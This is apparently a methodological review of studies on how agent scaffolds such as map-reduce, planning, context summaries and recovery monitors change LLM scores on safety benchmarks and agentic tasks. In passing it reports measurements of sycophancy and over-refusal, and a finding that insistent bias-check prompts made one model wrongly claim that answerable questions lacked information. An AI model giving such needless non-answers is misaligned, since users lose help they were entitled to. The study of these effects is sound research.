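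*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. Each of six models answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks in each of four configurations, which gave 62,808 answers. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and refusals (XSTest with OR-Bench, where a model should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones). The analysis uses 60,112 of the answers. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

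One configuration was a single direct call to the model. ReAct added a few simple tools, and the "multi-agent" configuration had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call. With a direct call, 75.9% of the answers were safe. ReAct and multi-agent were within one percentage point of that figure, but map-reduce reached only 68.6%. Map-reduce therefore lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

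The loss was concentrated in BBQ and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice tests, while the refusal score rose by 8.4 points, so the loss does not show that splitting up a task weakens a model's safety training. Gringras then recorded what each call in the map-reduce configuration received. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. The workers were therefore almost always answering open questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to options the workers had not seen.

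To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
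| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The five models lost 173 safe answers in total under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. It recovered none for Llama 4, however, and the interval for GPT-5.2's recovered share runs from 4% to 67%. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an informal account of the study, therefore overstates the result when it concludes that "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding."

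The repair also combined two changes, because the new worker prompt included both the options and an instruction to consider them. In addition, the repaired version ran separately from the original. Gringras has revised the paper since its publication in March 2026 and now acknowledges in it that these comparisons can't separate the loss due to format from the loss due to reasoning.

Other tests in the study suggest that the missing information is a more likely cause than the extra calls. In one, three calls each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers. On multiple-choice items, this gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, the same as a direct call. In another, DeepSeek answered 50 BBQ questions using two map-reduce implementations. Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points, while one built with the LangChain framework, whose workers also received the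 original question, lowered it by 4. Neither result can therefore be reported as the effect of map-reduce in general.

Gringras also kept a chain of four calls and changed only the wording of its instructions. Replacing neutral instructions with insistent demands to check for bias lowered Mistral's BBQ accuracy from 89.3% to 66.7%. The model often answered that the passage did not give enough information, even when it did. Demands to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score relative to a direct call. Gringras attributes these changes to the wording and not to the length of the chain. This explanation fits the BBQ results but fits Llama 4's TruthfulQA results less well, since 10.3 points of its 18.7-point gain appeared with the neutral chain.

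### A scaffold share of half a percent

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in individual answers, each scored 0 or 1, comes from each source.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

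The scaffold's 0.5% isn't directly comparable with the shares from the full grids, because those grids split only the variation between cell averages, while most of the variation here comes from some questions being harder than others. Recalculating from the paper's test statistics with only the model, the scaffold and their interaction included gives shares of about 62%, 19% and 20%, respectively.

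A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual models that cancel out. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over five models rose by only 0.4. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

### Three switches in one loop

Gringras looked for a faulty part after finding a loss. Wang and colleagues instead built a small scaffold, MH-Lab, in which they could switch off three parts one at a time. They kept the model, task instructions, underlying tools, stopping rules and limits the same.

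With context management on, the model summarises older history when the context fills up. Planning gives the model a tool for writing a plan and shows it the current plan on every turn. The third switch, tool exposure, gives the model a full description of every tool. When it is off, the model has to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. The researchers ran two models on all 107 medical tasks, three times per condition. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the change in score, in bold if its 95% interval excludes zero.

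| Tasks | Model | Full MH-Lab | Without summaries | Without planning | Tools behind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.10 | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.02 | **−0.04** |
| Facts in long records | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.88 | **−0.12** | −0.04 | **−0.14** |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Data workflows | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.12 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
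| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.06 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Browser work | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.44 | **−0.39** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.18 | **−0.17** | **−0.18** | **−0.15** |

Seven of the 24 changes are clearly negative, whereas chance alone would produce about one clear change, positive or negative. The logs help explain them. Without summaries, Qwen exceeded the context limit in 67 of its 72 browser runs, compared with none with summaries. Without a plan, GPT-OSS-120B gave up on browser tasks sooner, and its median number of turns fell from 176.5 to 63.

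Some effects did not show up in the scores. Removing the plan barely changed Qwen's score on clinical calculations, but the number of runs without a valid answer rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. When Qwen had to search for its tools, it used three times as many tokens on those calculations but scored the same. It usually found the right tool, then tried to call it by name, which MH-Lab rejected.

That result concerns MH-Lab's form of tool search. Claude Code lets a model call a tool directly after finding it, so the same switch might do little harm there. The planning switch also changes several things at once, since it removes the planning tool, the instructions to use it, the reminders and the displayed plan.

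### A switch that rarely matters

The large effect of summaries depends on a tight context limit. MH-Lab allowed 65,536 input tokens per request, half of GPT-OSS-120B's normal context window and a quarter of Qwen's. In the main experiment, which used the normal windows, scaffolds summarised their history in only 2–5% of runs.

A component that operates in a share $p$ of runs can change the average score by at most $p$, provided that the two versions otherwise behave identically. Wang and colleagues show that with $n$ pairs of runs, the expected $z$-statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) is then at most

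$$\sqrt{\frac{np}{1-p}}.$$

With 69 pairs and summaries in 2% of runs, the test statistic can reach at most 1.2, well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 96 pairs and summaries in 5% of runs, it can reach 2.2, but only if every summary turns a complete failure into a complete success. A null result from switching summaries on and off would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether they help when an agent needs them.

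The same component can also matter more in one scaffold than in another. The researchers limited the context to 80,000 tokens and switched off summaries in three existing scaffolds running Qwen on the long-record tasks. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.44 in OpenClaw and from 0.52 to 0.38 in Deep Agents, but stayed at 0.83 in Hermes. OpenClaw and Deep Agents stop when the history no longer fits, while Hermes trims it and continues.

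### Testing combinations

Hermes illustrates a general weakness of one-at-a-time tests. Suppose a scaffold has both summaries and trimming, and either is enough to keep a long job running. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only those two tests might discard both, and the agent would then crash.

Finding such dependencies requires testing combinations. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Testing the full scaffold and then removing one component at a time would have covered only six of these. Running a fraction of the 32 would also save runs, but some effects would be aliased, meaning that the results could not separate them from one another.

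Most of the components are short blocks of instructions, and the main model was the small Llama-3.1-8B. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. Over ten runs of 100 questions each, the agent averaged 0.233 with only tools and 0.177 with all five components (p = 0.023). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best combination (tools, structured reasoning and reflection) solved 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone.

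Liu reports that in all six pairs of model and benchmark, some smaller combination of scaffold parts did at least as well as the full set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best of many smaller sets will usually beat one full set by chance. The ten-run comparison is more trustworthy, and the advantage of tools alone remains when the run in which Liu first noticed it is excluded (p = 0.046).

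Testing every combination also shows how much a component's apparent value can depend on which other components are already switched on. The table gives the change in the HotpotQA score from adding each component, calculated from Liu's results.

| Component | Added to tools alone, one run | Added to tools alone, average of ten runs | Added to the other four, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.080 | −0.011 | −0.003 |
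| Memory | −0.104 | −0.006 | −0.044 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | −0.018 | +0.068 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | −0.040 | 0.000 |

In the single run, structured reasoning seems to hurt an agent with only tools and help one with all the other parts. A researcher who added parts to a simple scaffold would therefore have rejected structured reasoning, while one who removed parts from a full scaffold would have kept it.

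But much of this reversal is probably luck. The agent with only tools scored 0.284 in that run, well above its ten-run average, and all four differences in the first column are measured from that score. Over ten runs, only reflection's effect is clearly different from zero. Adding all four components together changed the score by −0.056, which is close to the sum of their separate effects, −0.075, so there is little sign of an interaction in the ten-run data.

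Liu's additive regression model of the 32 scores accounts for 91.6% of the variation and predicts held-out combinations better than a model with interactions between pairs of components. But the presence of tools alone accounts for 86% of the variation, partly because the tools include the command for submitting an answer. The main effects of the other four components explain only about two-fifths of the rest, so the additive model is a poor guide to which of those four to include.

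Liu also warns that adding components one at a time would get stuck on GSM8K, because adding any one component to tools makes the agent worse. The published scores contradict this. Adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result.

These problems may fade with stronger models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the HotpotQA score was 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all parts switched on, though this comparison comes from one run and agents had at most four steps. Liu's study gives good reason to test combinations of parts, but it doesn't show that large modern scaffolds have too many.

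### Placebos and matched counts

Many components contain both a rule for when to act and an action to take. A monitor, for example, decides when an agent is in trouble and then sends it a message. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review of 348 studies, separate the two. Let $\mu(d, r)$ be the average task score with decision rule $d$ and response $r$. Replacing both the old rule and response (0) with new ones (1) changes the score by

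$$\mu(d_1,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_0)=\big[\mu(d_1,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_1)\big]+\big[\mu(d_0,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new rule with the new response, and the second is the effect of the new response with the old rule. Calculating this split requires measuring a third system, $\mu(d_0, r_1)$. If the rule and the response interact, changing them in the other order gives a different split, as with the two engineers who disagreed about the new model and scaffold. Testing for an interaction requires measuring a fourth system, $\mu(d_1, r_0)$.

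An agent without a monitor in effect follows the rule of never intervening, so a better message can't have any effect under that rule. The second bracket is therefore zero by definition, and the calculation attributes the entire gain to the new rule, even if the better message produced all of it.

Zhang and Chang's main example is *Outcome Monitors*, a study by Panthi and Abdelfattah of agents working through tasks with deliberate faults. A monitor checked for signs of trouble and sent a warning with information about how to recover. With the complete package, agents finished 90 of 320 workflows, up from 35. This is good evidence for using the package, but it doesn't show that the monitor is good at detecting trouble.

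Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran a placebo, in which the agent received the same number of identical warnings at different moments. Agents finished 33 of 114 workflows with the monitor's timing and 32 with the placebo's. The difference of 0.9 percentage points has an interval from −4.4 to 6.1, so good timing might help a little but probably not much. Including the recovery information mattered more, raising the number of finished workflows from 30 to 43 out of 114 in a version that warned at every step.

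Matching the number of warnings was important. In the timing experiment, agents that got a warning at every step finished 46 workflows, 13 more than with the monitor's timing. But they also saw the list of recovery tools about 600 times in each group of tests, compared with 80 to 91 times with the monitor, and the extra exposure could explain the gain. The placebo sent warnings in the same workflows as the monitor, so it did not test whether that selection mattered. Testing it would require sending the same number of warnings to randomly selected workflows.

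A placebo has to keep everything except the feature under test. To check whether extra components hurt performance simply by making the prompt longer, Liu replaced real components with meaningless text of the same length. The agent's score fell from 0.198 to 0.031 when this padding replaced two components. Agents without tools averaged 0.043, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools as well. It would have been better to add the padding to an agent that kept its tools.

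### Conditions for a causal claim

To show that a scaffold, or one part of it, caused a change in score, a researcher first has to choose which systems to run instead of relying on the pairs that developers submitted. Discarding runs afterwards can undo the benefit of choosing them. In Gringras's multiple-choice data, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when those answers were excluded. Wang and colleagues excluded some MH-Lab runs because of technical failures, then recalculated the results counting every excluded run as a failure. All the clear effects kept their direction and remained significant.

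The researcher also has to attribute the effect to one defined change. That change may be a bundle, such as MH-Lab's planning switch or a whole product, as long as the researcher attributes the effect to the bundle and not to one of its parts. Everything else should stay the same, including the tools, which differed between scaffolds in Starace's GAIA experiment.

Researchers need to take particular care with budgets because a new component often adds computation. Zhang and Chang describe a study by Hajimiri and colleagues that compared an agent that learned reusable skills with a plain agent that was allowed extra steps. The plain agent solved 50.7% of the tasks using about 72,000 tokens per task, and the agent with skills solved 47.9% using about 107,000. Zhang and Chang give no uncertainty interval for the difference. If the plain agent had been held to its usual step limit, the skills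 might have looked useful. Agents with the same limit can still use different amounts of computation, so researchers should report both the limit and the actual use.

The old and new versions also need repeated runs during the same period. Few of the comparisons in Zhang and Chang's review meet even the basic requirements. Of the 94 records they examined in detail, 33 compared results on tasks that agents had carried out. Fourteen of those 33 reported the uncertainty of the difference, nine documented that the response stayed the same, and only three did both. Zhang and Chang did not choose the records at random, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

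Finally, the claim should name the models and tasks. In MH-Lab, with a limit of 65,536 input tokens per request, switching off summaries lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on 24 browser tasks by 0.17. The same switch had no clear effect on that model's scores for the other three kinds of task, so the result doesn't show that summaries help agents in general.
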